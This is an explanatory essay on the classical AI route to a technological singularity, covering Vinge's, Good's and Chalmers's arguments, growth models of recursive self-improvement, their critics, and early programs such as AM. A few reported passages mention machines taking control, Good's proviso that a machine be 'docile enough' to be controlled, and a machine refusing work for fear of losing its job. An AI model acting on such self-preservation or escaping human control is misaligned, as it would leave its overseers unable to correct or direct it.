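# The classical AI route to a technological singularity, from thinking computers to mobile robots

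## What the classical AI route is

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which technology has produced greater-than-human intelligence, which then drives change that people can no longer foresee or follow. Vernor Vinge, an American mathematician, computer scientist and science-fiction writer who died in 2024, gave the idea its name and best-known form. He thought several kinds of technology might lead there. In *Who's Afraid of First Movers?*, Vinge (2012) listed them for an audience and put "just classical artificial intelligence" at the top. In this route, people build a machine that becomes more intelligent than they are. The other routes make people smarter, or join people and devices into something smarter than any one person.

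### Vinge's singularity

Vinge first used the word "singularity" on a panel at an AI conference in 1982 and developed the idea for a NASA symposium in March 1993. In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) based the argument on a comparison with evolution. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection works, because each variation has to be tested in the world. People can try things out in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. A mind that ran such trials much faster still would be as far from present-day humans as humans are from the lower animals. It could also use its speed to make even more intelligent minds.

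The term "singularity" is an analogy. In mathematics, a singularity is a place where some regularity breaks down, and Vinge (2005) noted that nothing need become infinite there. In physics, it is a place where the rules change and what lies beyond is harder to know.

Vinge granted that any future is hard to predict. In the 2012 talk, he made the stronger claim that the world after a singularity would be unintelligible, even to someone whose friend had visited it by magic and come back to report. In a 2008 interview, published in *Remembering Vernor Vinge* (Orban, 2024), he compared people to a goldfish, which could not understand what he and his interviewer were doing. In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (2007), he wrote that later events would be as unimaginable "as opera is to a flatworm". Farming and the Industrial Revolution were not singularities in this sense, because the people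 who came after them were no more intelligent than the people before.

The goldfish analogy is open to doubt because people, unlike goldfish, have language and can often understand explanations of things they could never have discovered. Vinge conceded in 1993 that he had "only analogies to point to". The roboticist Hans Moravec raised a different objection when he met Vinge in 1982. He argued that someone who enhanced their own mind in step with the hardware would find the whole transition smooth and clear. Vinge remembered him saying, "I intend to ride that curve". That answer is not available on the classical route, because the machine becomes more intelligent while people watch from outside.

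Vinge also distinguished his idea from an older one. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam had recalled a conversation in which John von Neumann spoke of ever-accelerating technology approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race". Vinge took von Neumann to mean normal progress going very fast. Vinge thought a superhuman mind was essential to the singularity, and that without one, fast progress would produce only a glut of inventions that society never properly absorbed.

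### The routes and the dates

The 1993 essay gives four means. Computers might become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent. Large networks might wake up together with their users. The link between a person and a computer might grow so close that the user counts as superhuman. Biology might improve the human brain directly. By 2008 Vinge had five, in an essay for the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum whose list appears in Gizmodo's *Vernor Vinge's Latest Ideas About the Singularity in IEEE Spectrum*:

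- Artificial intelligence: people create superhuman intelligence in computers.
- Intelligence amplification: people become superhuman by coupling themselves closely to computers.
- Biomedical enhancement: people raise their own intelligence by improving how the brain works.
- The internet: humanity, with its networks, computers and databases, becomes effective enough to count as a superhuman being.
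- Digital Gaia: the network of small processors embedded in everyday objects becomes such a being.

The last was a later addition. Vinge told Richard Marshall, in an undated interview for the magazine 3:AM, that the 1993 essay had mentioned it only in passing. He also said that pure machine scenarios were "just one or two of the possibilities", and he expected all five to mix. In 1993 he had thought amplification was very likely the easier route.

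Vinge also dated the event, saying he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He named calendar years because, as Charles Platt had pointed out, AI enthusiasts had been making thirty-year predictions for thirty years. He stood by his prediction in *Superhuman Imagination*, a 2007 interview with Reason, and again at an AI conference in 2010. There, in *The Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2010), he called the singularity the most likely non-catastrophic outcome for the relatively near future. At the end of 2026, four years of his predicted range remain.

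The predicted window for the classical AI route rests almost wholly on hardware. At a workshop in 1992, most participants accepted Moravec's estimate that computers would match the raw power of the brain in ten to forty years. A minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than people generally believed, in which case the computers of the day might have been ten orders of magnitude less powerful than the brain. Twenty years later, Vinge called both the hardware trend and the estimate of the brain's power "highly dubious", and added that nobody had a good idea of what the software would be. The window is therefore an estimate of when sufficient hardware might exist, and a much weaker guide to when anyone would know what to run on it.

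### Three meanings of one word

People now use "singularity" for several different things, sometimes within a few months of each other. Sam Altman, who runs the AI company OpenAI, wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." In July 2026 he said on a podcast, "We're now, like, in the singularity", which ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) explained as the threshold at which AI can improve itself. In December he placed humanity "on the eve of the singularity". Sanders (2026) observed in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* that the term has no agreed measurable threshold and no set date, and without such a threshold nobody can say which of these remarks is right.

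The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) untangled three meanings, and gave each a modest core claim and a strong one.

The original sense of "singularity" is unpredictability, which Yudkowsky credits to Vinge under the name "event horizon". Its core claim is that minds better than human ones will make a future different in kind from anything before. In its strong form, the claim is that nobody can predict that future at all, because knowing what a superhuman mind would do requires being as intelligent as it is. For instance, knowing where the chess computer Deep Blue will move requires playing at its level.

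Accelerating change is the claim that advances in technology speed up further advances, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming. The strong form adds that the trends are smooth enough to predict when inventions will arrive. The idea is more than a century old. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), a history of such forecasts, traces it to the historian Henry Adams and reports that he derived a "Law of Acceleration" in 1904 from the doubling rate of coal extraction. In 1960 von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted a curve to two thousand years of world population and found that it reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) recalled that forecast in *The Singularity Has a Distribution* a month before the date. The population was still finite when the day came. The failed forecast counts against extrapolating a curve beyond the point where it makes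 sense, but it has no bearing on superhuman minds, which played no part in the fit.

An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop, proposed by the statistician I. J. Good in 1965, in which machines design ever better machines. Yudkowsky's core claim is only that the loop closes once technology can improve on the intelligence that makes technology. In the strong version, each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction, and the process accelerates until it reaches physical limits.

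Yudkowsky argued that the core claims support one another, while the strong ones tend to conflict. Someone who extends the historical growth of computing power to describe the year 2099, after smarter-than-human AI has arrived, assumes that the future stays predictable and that progress keeps its old pace once machines do the designing. Vinge drew on all three ideas and mostly avoided the conflict. He used the trend to date the arrival of superhuman intelligence and the feedback to explain the speed of what followed, but he offered little more than analogies about the world after that. Vinge and many others expect machines to surpass people through an explosion, but a slower process with the same result would also count as a singularity.

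### What "classical" means

AI researchers often use "classical AI" to mean programming in which people write symbols and rules by hand. Vinge used the phrase more loosely. In his 2010 notes, he wrote that the starkest evidence of progress in "the classical AI area" was the spread through the sciences of computer-run models and Bayesian methods, which revise probabilities as data come in. He named self-driving cars and machine translation as the next tests of the field. In the 2012 talk, he put a project of the inventor Ray Kurzweil under the same heading and looked forward to more events like the victory of Watson, IBM's question-answering system, on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. The classical route in his sense therefore includes neural networks that learn from examples as well as hand-written rules.

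On the classical AI route, the machine is superhuman in its own right. On the other routes, the superhuman intelligence is a person, a crowd of people with their computers, or a network of devices, none of which is especially smart. The distinction is less clear in practice, because Vinge expected advances in AI to help amplify human intelligence, and vice versa. A laboratory in which scientists direct a team of AI programs might do superhuman work by either description. One way to classify such a case is to ask whether the programs could still do the work without the scientists.

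Computers don't have to be conscious to meet the test. The 1993 essay mentioned computers that are "awake", in quotation marks, but the later lists require only superhuman intelligence.

### Where robots fit

On the classical AI route, a machine may become intelligent through having a robot body, or it may already be intelligent and use one to act on the world.

The strong form of the first idea is the embodiment thesis, that general intelligence can arise only in a system that senses and acts through a body. When the interviewer from Reason asked whether consciousness needs a body with feelings, Vinge said the view might be mere parochialism, but noted that it had been "a selling point for mobile-robot research". He guessed that emotions arise most naturally when a creature has to adapt broad goals to the threats and promises of a complicated world. He added that the computer need not be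 inside the robot.

A milder version treats the body as a good guide but not a necessity. *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, on the site Writings by Ray Kurzweil, proposes that engineers retrace the history of vertebrate nervous systems by building increasingly complex animal-like robots. It argues that this is easier the second time because engineers can follow the path evolution took. Moravec's forecast, in Scientific American's *Rise of the Robots*, that robot brains would start to rival human intelligence by 2050 belongs to this tradition.

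Vinge's test for a robot acting in the world was whether it could clean a bachelor's bathroom that nobody had prepared for it. In a 2012 talk, he said such a robot would come "very close to satisfying the singularity". He had long looked down on robots that worked only in rooms fitted with markers and edge detectors, but by then he had softened. He reasoned that animals also rely on surroundings that hundreds of millions of years of shared evolution have filled with cues, and that cities would fill up with aids for machines anyway. A robot that succeeds in a demonstration in a prepared room may be useful at once but still lack the general competence that made cleaning the bathroom seem a hard test.

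### Five steps along the route

A machine could go part of the way and stop. The route comes apart into five steps:

1. A machine matches people in general ability, across nearly all the kinds of thinking that people do.
2. It surpasses the best people, again in general and not at a single task.
3. It improves its successors, by doing some of the work of designing the next system.
4. The improvement feeds on itself, so that each better system brings the next gain sooner.
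5. The effects reach the physical world, in things built, moved, cured or destroyed.

In a 1995 remark in Elon University's collection of predictions, Vinge called it "only a small leap" from machines as smart as humans to smarter ones that people would "make – or cause to be made". "Cause to be made" could mean that machines would build the smarter ones. In that case, a system would improve its successors before any machine had surpassed people, and steps 2 and 3 would switch order.

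He also distinguished two kinds of superhuman intelligence. "Weak superhumanity" is a human-like mind running very fast, and "strong superhumanity" is a mind of a better kind. He suggested that a dog's mind running at enormous speed might never produce one human insight. Steps 1 and 2 also both assume that minds can be ranked. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports the criticism that Kurzweil and the philosopher Nick Bostrom treat intelligence as a single quantity on which every agent has a place. Real systems are much better at some tasks than others. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion but could do nothing else, so it was superhuman only in a narrow sense and did not achieve step 1.

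The term "recursive self-improvement" covers both improving a successor and self-sustaining feedback, so the difference is easy to miss. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026) uses it for any case in which AI helps to build better AI, even if people still do almost all the work or the gains soon fade. By that standard, step 3 happened early, since Ord's examples include a 2016 system that found better ways to train neural networks.

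Step 4 asks for more, and a little mathematics shows what. Let *A* be the capability of the AI, and suppose that it grows at a rate proportional to *A* raised to some power *p*:

d*A*/d*t* = *kA*<sup>*p*</sup>

If *p* equals 1, capability doubles at regular intervals. If *p* is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the one before, so the loop still operates but weakens. If *p* exceeds 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and the equation reaches infinity at a finite date. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this literally; the model would stop fitting first. He also shows that growth can accelerate without reaching infinity at a finite date. If the rate is proportional to *A* log *A*, capability outgrows every exponential curve but remains finite at every moment. For capability to reach infinity at a finite date, the time between a system and its improved successor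 would have to shrink towards zero.

Vinge left the length of the transition open. A "soft takeoff" would last years, and people would dispute even when it began and ended. A "hard takeoff" would last perhaps less than a hundred hours. He found a hard takeoff frightening and said that most of his friends thought it very unlikely. He again argued for it by analogy, comparing it to the rise of humans among the animals and to a computer worm that, as he recalled, had reached its accessible targets worldwide within about 20 minutes. The worm is weak support because it copied itself quickly without improving its abilities.

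Physical effects may come last, or the feedback may depend on them. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* distinguishes feedback loops in software, chip technology and chip production. AI will probably automate the software loop first, and new software takes the least time to produce. Chip production will probably come last because it requires building factories. If better software alone can sustain the acceleration, step 4 can happen inside a data centre with little visible outside. If it can't, the machines must act on the physical world before the feedback can take hold. When Marshall asked whether a singularity could pass unnoticed, Vinge said that one made purely by AI might be harder to perceive, but he expected "spectacular physical effects" in any case.

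None of the steps guarantees another. A welding robot changes the physical world without matching anyone's general ability, and a program can speed up the design of a successor that does only the same modest job. In his 1993 essay, Vinge described how the route might stall. Computers grow very powerful, but their improvement levels off because nobody has automated the design work that further progress needs. No machine wakes up, and no runaway begins. He wrote that people would probably remember the period as a golden age, and that it would also be "an end of progress".

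## I. J. Good's ultraintelligent machine

In Vinge's stalled future, progress levels off because nobody automates the design of better machines. I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on breaking German codes, believed that a sufficiently intelligent machine would take over that design work. He argued this in 1965 in a few sentences near the start of a long paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. In much of the later debate about an intelligence explosion, writers have tried to repair or refute his argument.

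### The argument of 1965

Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good wrote that there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

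Good's definition does imply that an ultraintelligent machine would be better than people at designing machines, but only because the definition covers every intellectual activity. A program that beat every person at chess, translation and theorem-proving would not qualify if it were poor at engineering. His argument that this would lead to an intelligence explosion is weaker. If people build a machine that designs better than they do, it can design something better than itself, because it is only as good as people could make it. If the new machine is also a better designer, it can repeat the step. The machines would then keep improving, but the argument sets no minimum size for each improvement and no maximum time for making it, so they could improve forever without passing a modest limit.

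Turing had come close to the idea in a 1951 lecture, "Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory". He expected thinking machines to surpass human abilities before long and eventually to take control, but he imagined them becoming smarter by talking to one another. Good added the idea that machines would design their successors. He had already described this in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), where he wrote that people would no longer need to work. He thought that whether the result was a utopia or the extermination of the human race would depend on how the machines handled the problem, so the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings.

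Later writers often drop the proviso about docility. For example, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) quoted the passage in *The Singularity* but stopped just before the proviso. The proviso assumes a lot, because people would have to learn from the machine how to control it. Good also considered a machine that refused to design a better one for fear of losing its job, and answered that it could instead improve itself gradually by acquiring new equipment. Good (1962) had wanted there to be eventually only one such machine, controlled by the United Nations, because several might come into conflict.

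Good also answered an economic objection in the 1965 paper. B. V. Bowden, an early writer on computers, had said on British television that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since the usual method of making human brains was easier. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary ability would be poor value, but he thought it fairly probable that anyone who could build one could build an ultraintelligent machine for twice the price. He gave no evidence for this figure, which assumes that the human level is not especially hard to surpass. An economist had put the value of John Maynard Keynes to the world at £100 billion or more, and Good suggested that an ultraintelligent machine might be worth a million times as much, a "megakeynes", "although the sign is uncertain", meaning that the value could be negative.

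Good thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century, but no one did. His guesses about its design were more accurate. He expected a very large artificial neural network with millions of units working in parallel, which would learn from reward and punishment much as a child does and would handle ordinary language with ease. He suggested that tiny radio transmitters might connect the neurons, and that the machine would be easier to teach if it were "somewhat of a robot", because a robot's actions are concrete. The strongest systems of 2026 are large neural networks that learn partly by reinforcement and run on many chips in parallel, though they do not use radio transmitters to connect their neurons and most do not have bodies.

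### Chalmers's reconstruction

Chalmers restated Good's argument as a set of premises, so that an opponent would have to say which one was wrong. He used "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent person, and "AI++" for one as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. His premises are that there will be AI, that AI will soon lead to AI+, and that AI+ will soon lead to AI++. He allowed centuries for AI and decades for each later step. All three premises carry the condition "absent defeaters", meaning that nothing stops intelligent systems from using their abilities to build others. A nuclear war would be a defeater, as would a decision by people or machines not to continue. Chalmers thought a lack of motivation was the most likely kind.

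He gave two main reasons to expect AI. The brain appears to be a machine, so people should eventually be able to simulate it. And evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to do it faster.

To get from AI to AI+, people need a method they can extend. Programmers can usually improve a program, and researchers can usually improve a learning algorithm or train it for longer. But beyond a certain point, making a brain simulation more accurate does not make it more intelligent. Chalmers expected simulated brains to help mainly by speeding up the search for other methods.

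The last premise describes Good's intelligence explosion. A machine more intelligent than its makers builds another that exceeds it by at least as large a factor, and each new machine does the same. This works only if an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems, which Chalmers called the proportionality thesis.

The result depends heavily on the thesis. If every generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, 49 generations are enough for a hundredfold gain. Chalmers also described a case in which a 10% gain leads to a 5% gain, then 2.5%, and so on. Those machines improve forever but never get more than about 21% above the starting point.

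Chalmers defended the thesis by saying that a 10% gain in the relevant abilities would probably bring breakthroughs worth much more than 10%. His example was Turing, whose relatively small advantage in design ability over an average person seemed to make the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing important.

The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, raised two objections to this example. First, it comes from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made, so it provides little evidence about the hundredth generation of machines. Second, it treats intelligence and design ability as the same thing. Thorstad argued that many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than he was but much less able to design such a machine.

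Chalmers had a partial answer to the second fault, because he had also stated the argument without mentioning intelligence. This version needs only an ability, such as programming, that people can build into a machine at a higher level than their own, and for which any increase brings a proportionate increase in the ability to create systems with still more of it. That ability would explode, and other abilities would also increase if they depended on it closely enough. This version avoids the confusion, but it allows programming ability to grow rapidly while, for example, the ability to settle political disputes barely improves. It also doesn't fix the first fault, since proportionality still has to hold generation after generation. In a later reply to 26 commentaries, Chalmers expressed mild disappointment that none of them had concentrated on the proportionality thesis.

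### The feedback as an equation

An equation that economists use for research turns the thesis into something people could measure. Let *A* be software efficiency, the amount of useful AI work that a given computer can do, and let *R* be the research effort that goes into raising it. Then

d*A*/d*t* = *c* · *R*<sup>*λ*</sup> · *A*<sup>1−*β*</sup>

The constant *c* only sets the units. The exponent *λ* measures the effect of adding researchers. If *λ* = 1, doubling the effort doubles the rate of progress, and if it is lower, researchers partly duplicate one another's work. The exponent *β* measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. Dividing both sides by *A* gives the percentage growth rate, which is proportional to *R*<sup>*λ*</sup>/*A*<sup>*β*</sup>. If *β* = 1, every doubling of efficiency halves the growth rate that a team of fixed size can achieve.

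A growing team can make up for this. Growth in efficiency stays steady as long as *R*<sup>*λ*</sup> rises as fast as *A*<sup>*β*</sup>, and efficiency then doubles *λ*/*β* times for each doubling of research effort. This ratio is called the research returns, *r*. Even if *r* were 0.5, a laboratory could keep efficiency doubling at regular intervals by quadrupling its research effort over each interval.

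If AI running on a fixed stock of computers does all the research, doubling efficiency lets the same computers do twice as much research, so *R* grows in proportion to *A*. Each doubling of efficiency therefore doubles research effort, which is enough for *r* more doublings of efficiency. The feedback speeds up if *r* is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. In the simpler equation of the previous section, the exponent *p* is 1 + *λ* − *β*, which is also above 1 when *r* is above 1.

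The speed of the process follows from the same substitution. With *R* proportional to *A*, the growth rate is proportional to *A*<sup>*λ*−*β*</sup>, so each doubling takes

*q* = 2<sup>*β*−*λ*</sup>

times as long as the one before. Suppose that the first doubling takes 12 months and that *β* = 1:

| *λ* (and *r*) | *q* | Tenth doubling takes | First ten doublings take |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.32 | 0.8 | 1.6 months | 54 months |
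| 1 | 1 | 12 months | 120 months |
| 0.68 | 1.25 | 89 months | 399 months |

Ten doublings multiply efficiency by about a thousand. When *q* is 1, growth is exponential and the ten doublings take ten years. When *q* is 1.25, they take more than thirty, even though AI is doing all the research and the process still counts as recursive self-improvement in Ord's broad sense. When *q* is 0.8, the doublings take 12 months, 9.6, 7.7 and so on. These times add up to 12/(1 − 0.8) = 60 months, so under the equation an unlimited number of doublings happen within five years.

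A *λ* above 1 is hard to believe, since it means doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace. But *q* depends only on the difference between the exponents, so *λ* = 1 with *β* = 0.68 gives the same timetable. With those values, the difficulty of further improvements grows more slowly than efficiency.

The model reaches infinity only because it treats progress as continuous and the exponents as permanent. By the twentieth doubling in the model, the AI has only five days to find an improvement, test it, train a successor and put it to work. By the thirty-first, it has eleven hours. If each doubling needed at least a month, growth would settle into one doubling a month from the thirteenth onwards, which is extremely fast but finite at every date. Efficiency must also have a ceiling, because any task takes some minimum number of operations. One contributor to *Comments on Vinge's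 Singularity* remarked that "a simple resistive term" is enough to make any singularity non-singular, and that something, such as faults and power failures, always provides one.

Earlier arguments had the same structure. Chalmers quoted a 1996 version by Yudkowsky, in which researchers who run on computers double computing speed every two years of their own working time. The first doubling takes two calendar years, the next takes one, the third takes six months, and the whole series adds up to four years. In the notation used here, *q* is 0.5. Yudkowsky later marked the article obsolete. Thorstad described a model by Nick Bostrom in which intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and reaches infinity at 18. The equation is least believable for growth beyond the first thousandfold, all of which it places in the last three days or so.

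Even if efficiency could rise only a thousandfold before reaching its ceiling, a *q* of 0.8 in the worked example would get it there in four and a half years instead of ten. The early growth would look less dramatic than the usual picture of an intelligence explosion. The economics writer Noah Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, summed up the explosions in Vinge's fiction as AI becoming "godlike nearly instantaneously" once it passes a threshold. In the example, the first two doublings take almost 22 months, and an observer might easily mistake them for ordinary fast progress.

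### Ideas that get harder to find

Thorstad compared research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks. People catch the easy fish first, and each later one takes longer. The evidence on *β* comes mainly from older industries. In the 1950s, American regulators approved more than forty new drugs for every billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation. By the 2000s, they approved fewer than one. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60%, while growth in crop yields fell by 15%.

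In a 2020 paper that Thorstad cites, the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found the same pattern in computer chips. From 1971 to 2014, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, in line with Moore's law. But keeping up that pace took eighteen times as much research in 2014 as in 1971.

An eighteenfold increase in research effort is a little over four doublings, while the number of transistors doubled more than twenty times during those 43 years. Each doubling of effort therefore produced about five doublings of transistors, which puts *r* at roughly 5. Ideas became much harder to find, but transistor counts still grew much faster than research effort, so the figures are not strong evidence against an explosion. Falling research productivity shows that *β* is above zero, but the feedback speeds up unless *β* is at least as large as *λ*. In drug research *β* may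 well be that large, so the answer can differ from field to field. The later section on AI that does AI research covers attempts to measure *r* for AI software itself.

Yudkowsky made a related reply in a 2013 paper, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. He argued that the historical records show what people achieved with brains that stayed the same. If chip designers had run on the chips they were designing, each new generation would have given them more thinking time, and progress would have followed a different curve. He also pointed to human evolution. Our brains are only three or four times as large as a chimpanzee's, and he saw no sign of diminishing returns to natural selection as they evolved.

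Thorstad answers that the fishing-out of ideas is a property of the problem, so a better researcher faces it too. That is correct, but it concerns only *β*, and the outcome also depends on *R*, the subject of Yudkowsky's point. Thorstad also warned that even slightly diminishing returns have a very large effect when they compound over many cycles. This warning leaves out the growing research effort, which also compounds.

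The objection is more serious if the exponents change. A field might have an *r* of 5 while it is young and 0.5 once the best ideas are gone, so the feedback would speed up for a while and then slow down. The chip record does not rule this out for software, and evolution is a poor guide to it. Natural selection had hundreds of millions of years to produce the precursors of the human brain, and nobody knows how many easy improvements remained when the human brain evolved.

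### Bottlenecks and measures

In the worked example, research effort grows exactly as fast as software efficiency, but bottlenecks would prevent that. Thorstad borrowed an illustration from the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues: if nine tenths of a process can go faster without limit and the remaining tenth cannot go faster at all, the whole process can become only ten times faster. The AI researcher François Chollet made the same point about science in the clip *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*, from the AI Podcast. He called self-improvement "absolutely a real thing", but said it typically does not explode, because when people improve one part of a system, another part becomes the bottleneck.

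A tenfold limit on the speedup would still allow ten years of research in one, and researchers often find ways to do without the slow part. Chalmers also noted that a modest gain in intelligence, combined with a large gain in speed, would produce some of the effects of an explosion. But a bottleneck raises the value of *r* above which the feedback speeds up. If experiments and human decisions hold back research effort so that it grows only as the square root of software efficiency, *r* must be above 2. The most disputed bottleneck is the supply of computing power for experiments, which the section on AI research also covers.

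Research effort might respond even less than that. Neil Thompson and colleagues, whose work Thorstad cites, examined chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reservoirs. In each case, exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. Vinge's *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* had already suggested that the singularity might fail to happen because the best possible software improves only in proportion to the logarithm of the hardware's power. If research effort behaved like that and *β* were above zero, no value of *r* would be high enough, because the growing difficulty of the problem would eventually overtake the logarithm.

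Whether progress counts as linear or exponential depends on the measure. Chess players are rated on the Elo scale, which is logarithmic, so a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one and a lead of 800 means a hundred to one. A program that gains 50 points every year makes linear progress in its rating, but its odds against a fixed opponent grow exponentially. Chalmers had conceded that wherever his argument succeeds on one measure of intelligence, it almost certainly fails on some rescaled one, such as a logarithmic measure.

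Thorstad turned the same difficulty against believers in an explosion. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had grown in proportion, computers would have become about 33 million times more intelligent, which few people would accept. He asked anyone who does accept it to explain why such a quantity should also measure the ability to design intelligent systems. The equation suggests how to meet this fair demand. We only need to know how much useful research a set of computers does before and after an improvement, so *A* and *R* need not measure intelligence. A laboratory can try to measure that research directly.

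Thorstad's remaining objections concern physical limits and the burden of proof. Transistors are approaching the size of atoms, chips overheat, and new factories cost billions of dollars. Chalmers replied to arguments of this type that human thought is unlikely to be anywhere near the physical limits, but Thorstad claims that growth slows long before reaching them. His evidence also applies mainly to hardware. In the worked example, nobody makes a better chip, so the end of Moore's law would not by itself stop the feedback.

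Thorstad argues that sustained growth at such speed is an extraordinary claim, and that nobody has supported it with extraordinary evidence. The evidence needed depends on how far the growth has to go. He disputes growth through several orders of magnitude, up to Chalmers's gap between a mouse and a person, but allows that research with diminishing returns may still go "a hop, skip or jump" beyond present knowledge. Even a small advance might make a machine more intelligent than any person, and Vinge's singularity would not require the explosion to continue to AI++.

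### Intelligence and its situation

Chollet had attacked a deeper premise, that intelligence is a quantity inside the brain, in a 2017 essay, *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*. He argued that intelligence also depends on a body, an environment and a culture. Most of what people can do comes from the language, tools and knowledge that earlier generations left them. Chollet pointed out that most people with exceptionally high IQs achieve nothing exceptional. If he is right, a machine that improves its own "brain" will soon reach limits set by its surroundings. On this view, it is civilisation as a whole that improves itself, and it has done so for a long time without an intelligence explosion.

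Yudkowsky responded in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by MIRI, the research institute he co-founded. Chollet had complained that believers in an explosion treat intelligence as "a kind of superpower" that gives its owners almost supernatural control over their environment. Yudkowsky called this a good description of a human being from a chimpanzee's perspective, and added that the civilisation of 2017 could be said to have "magic" from the standpoint of 1517. He also cited the recent rapid gains of Go programs as a sign that machine ability can rise quickly without any self-improvement.

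The chimpanzee is the better of the two comparisons. No amount of schooling would teach a chimpanzee physics, so some differences between brains matter in any situation. The comparison with 1517 helps Chollet more than Yudkowsky, because people then had much the same brains as people today and differed in their accumulated knowledge and equipment.

But an AI system would begin with everything people have written down, and whatever one copy learned could pass to all the others. Chollet's argument is strongest where knowledge comes from observing the world rather than from thinking, as in a drug trial that takes years however clever its designers are. It is weakest in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check an idea almost at once. The design of AI software falls between the two, since many ideas are quick to write down but need an expensive training run to test.

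### Would anyone buy the result?

In *Singularity draft review* (2005), a review of a book by Kurzweil, the economist John Quiggin asked how an explosion in computing would affect the rest of the economy. He assumed that computing would keep getting cheaper at the pace of Moore's law and looked at the demand for it. Whether total spending on computing rises or falls depends on the elasticity of demand, which describes how much more people buy as the price falls. Spending rises if the elasticity is above 1, meaning that people buy more than twice as much when the price halves, and falls if it is below 1.

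If the elasticity is above 1, computing takes over a growing share of the economy, and that share improves as fast as computing does. Quiggin's example was communications, where technical progress jumped from 4 or 5% a year to 70% around 1990 in the parts that went digital. If the elasticity is below 1, computing becomes almost free and stops adding to growth, while transport, housing and everything else carry on as before. Only a value very close to 1 gives the steady growth of about 3% a year that rich countries were used to, a balance economists call a knife-edge. Quiggin thought the actual value was slightly above 1 and might stay near there because in problems like weather forecasting, even linear improvement takes exponential growth in computing.

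Quiggin reposted the review on 19 October 2026 as *The Singularity has been postponed*, with the subtitle "Like fusion power, superhuman AI is 20 years away". He posted it again on 29 November as *The singularity and the knife-edge*, with a new introduction about the AI boom. He wrote that demand for AI is growing fast as it gets cheaper, but perhaps not fast enough to repay the companies building the data centres. AI might transform some fields, such as coding and mathematics, and leave others largely as they were, in which case most of the investment would be lost. Quiggin found this outcome "a bit more plausible" than a takeover of the economy, but said nobody could tell for sure.

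The objection concerns the effects of an explosion more than the feedback itself, a distinction Yudkowsky made in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. A laboratory that uses its own computers to improve its own software can start on the next improvement without first selling the last one. But it still has to pay for the computers, and if customers lose interest, investors may too. The feedback could then stop for lack of money while *r* was still above 1.

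The elasticity of demand also depends on what the machines for sale can do. Figures from past decades measure demand for machines that calculate, store and transmit. A machine that could do any office job, or run a research programme on its own, would compete for the money employers now spend on wages, a far larger market than computing has ever had. Quiggin allowed for this in November, when he wrote that AI will grow fast enough to take over the economy if superintelligent agents become a reality.

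## Eurisko and Cyc, two attempts to build intelligence by hand

Good expected a machine to take over its own improvement once it was more intelligent than its designers. Douglas Lenat, an American computer scientist who died in 2023, tried to start the process much earlier, with programs that had very little intelligence. One of them, Eurisko, could rewrite the rules that guided its own work. When progress stalled, Lenat concluded that such a program needed common sense, and he spent the rest of his career writing it down in a project called Cyc.

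### AM and its agenda

As a graduate student at Stanford, Lenat wrote a program in which about a hundred imitation experts worked together to write another program. They succeeded but could do nothing else, because he had given each expert only the facts needed for that job. Lenat said in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984) that having a specific target had made the job too easy. He decided to write a program "that doesn't know where it's going", and chose mathematics as its subject because mathematicians can play with ideas without a particular goal.

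In his doctoral thesis, *AM*, Lenat (1976) described a program called the Automated Mathematician, or AM. It started with 115 concepts from elementary set theory, such as union and equality. Each concept was a record with about 25 slots for its definition, examples, generalisations, worth and so on. Most of the slots were empty, and AM had about 250 heuristics, or rules of thumb, for filling them.

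AM worked from an agenda, a list of tasks such as "find examples of set union", each with the reasons for doing it. The program took the task with the best reasons and ran the heuristics that applied to it. These might fill a slot, create a new concept or add tasks to the agenda. AM dropped dull concepts and gave the most interesting ones their own records, with empty slots to fill.

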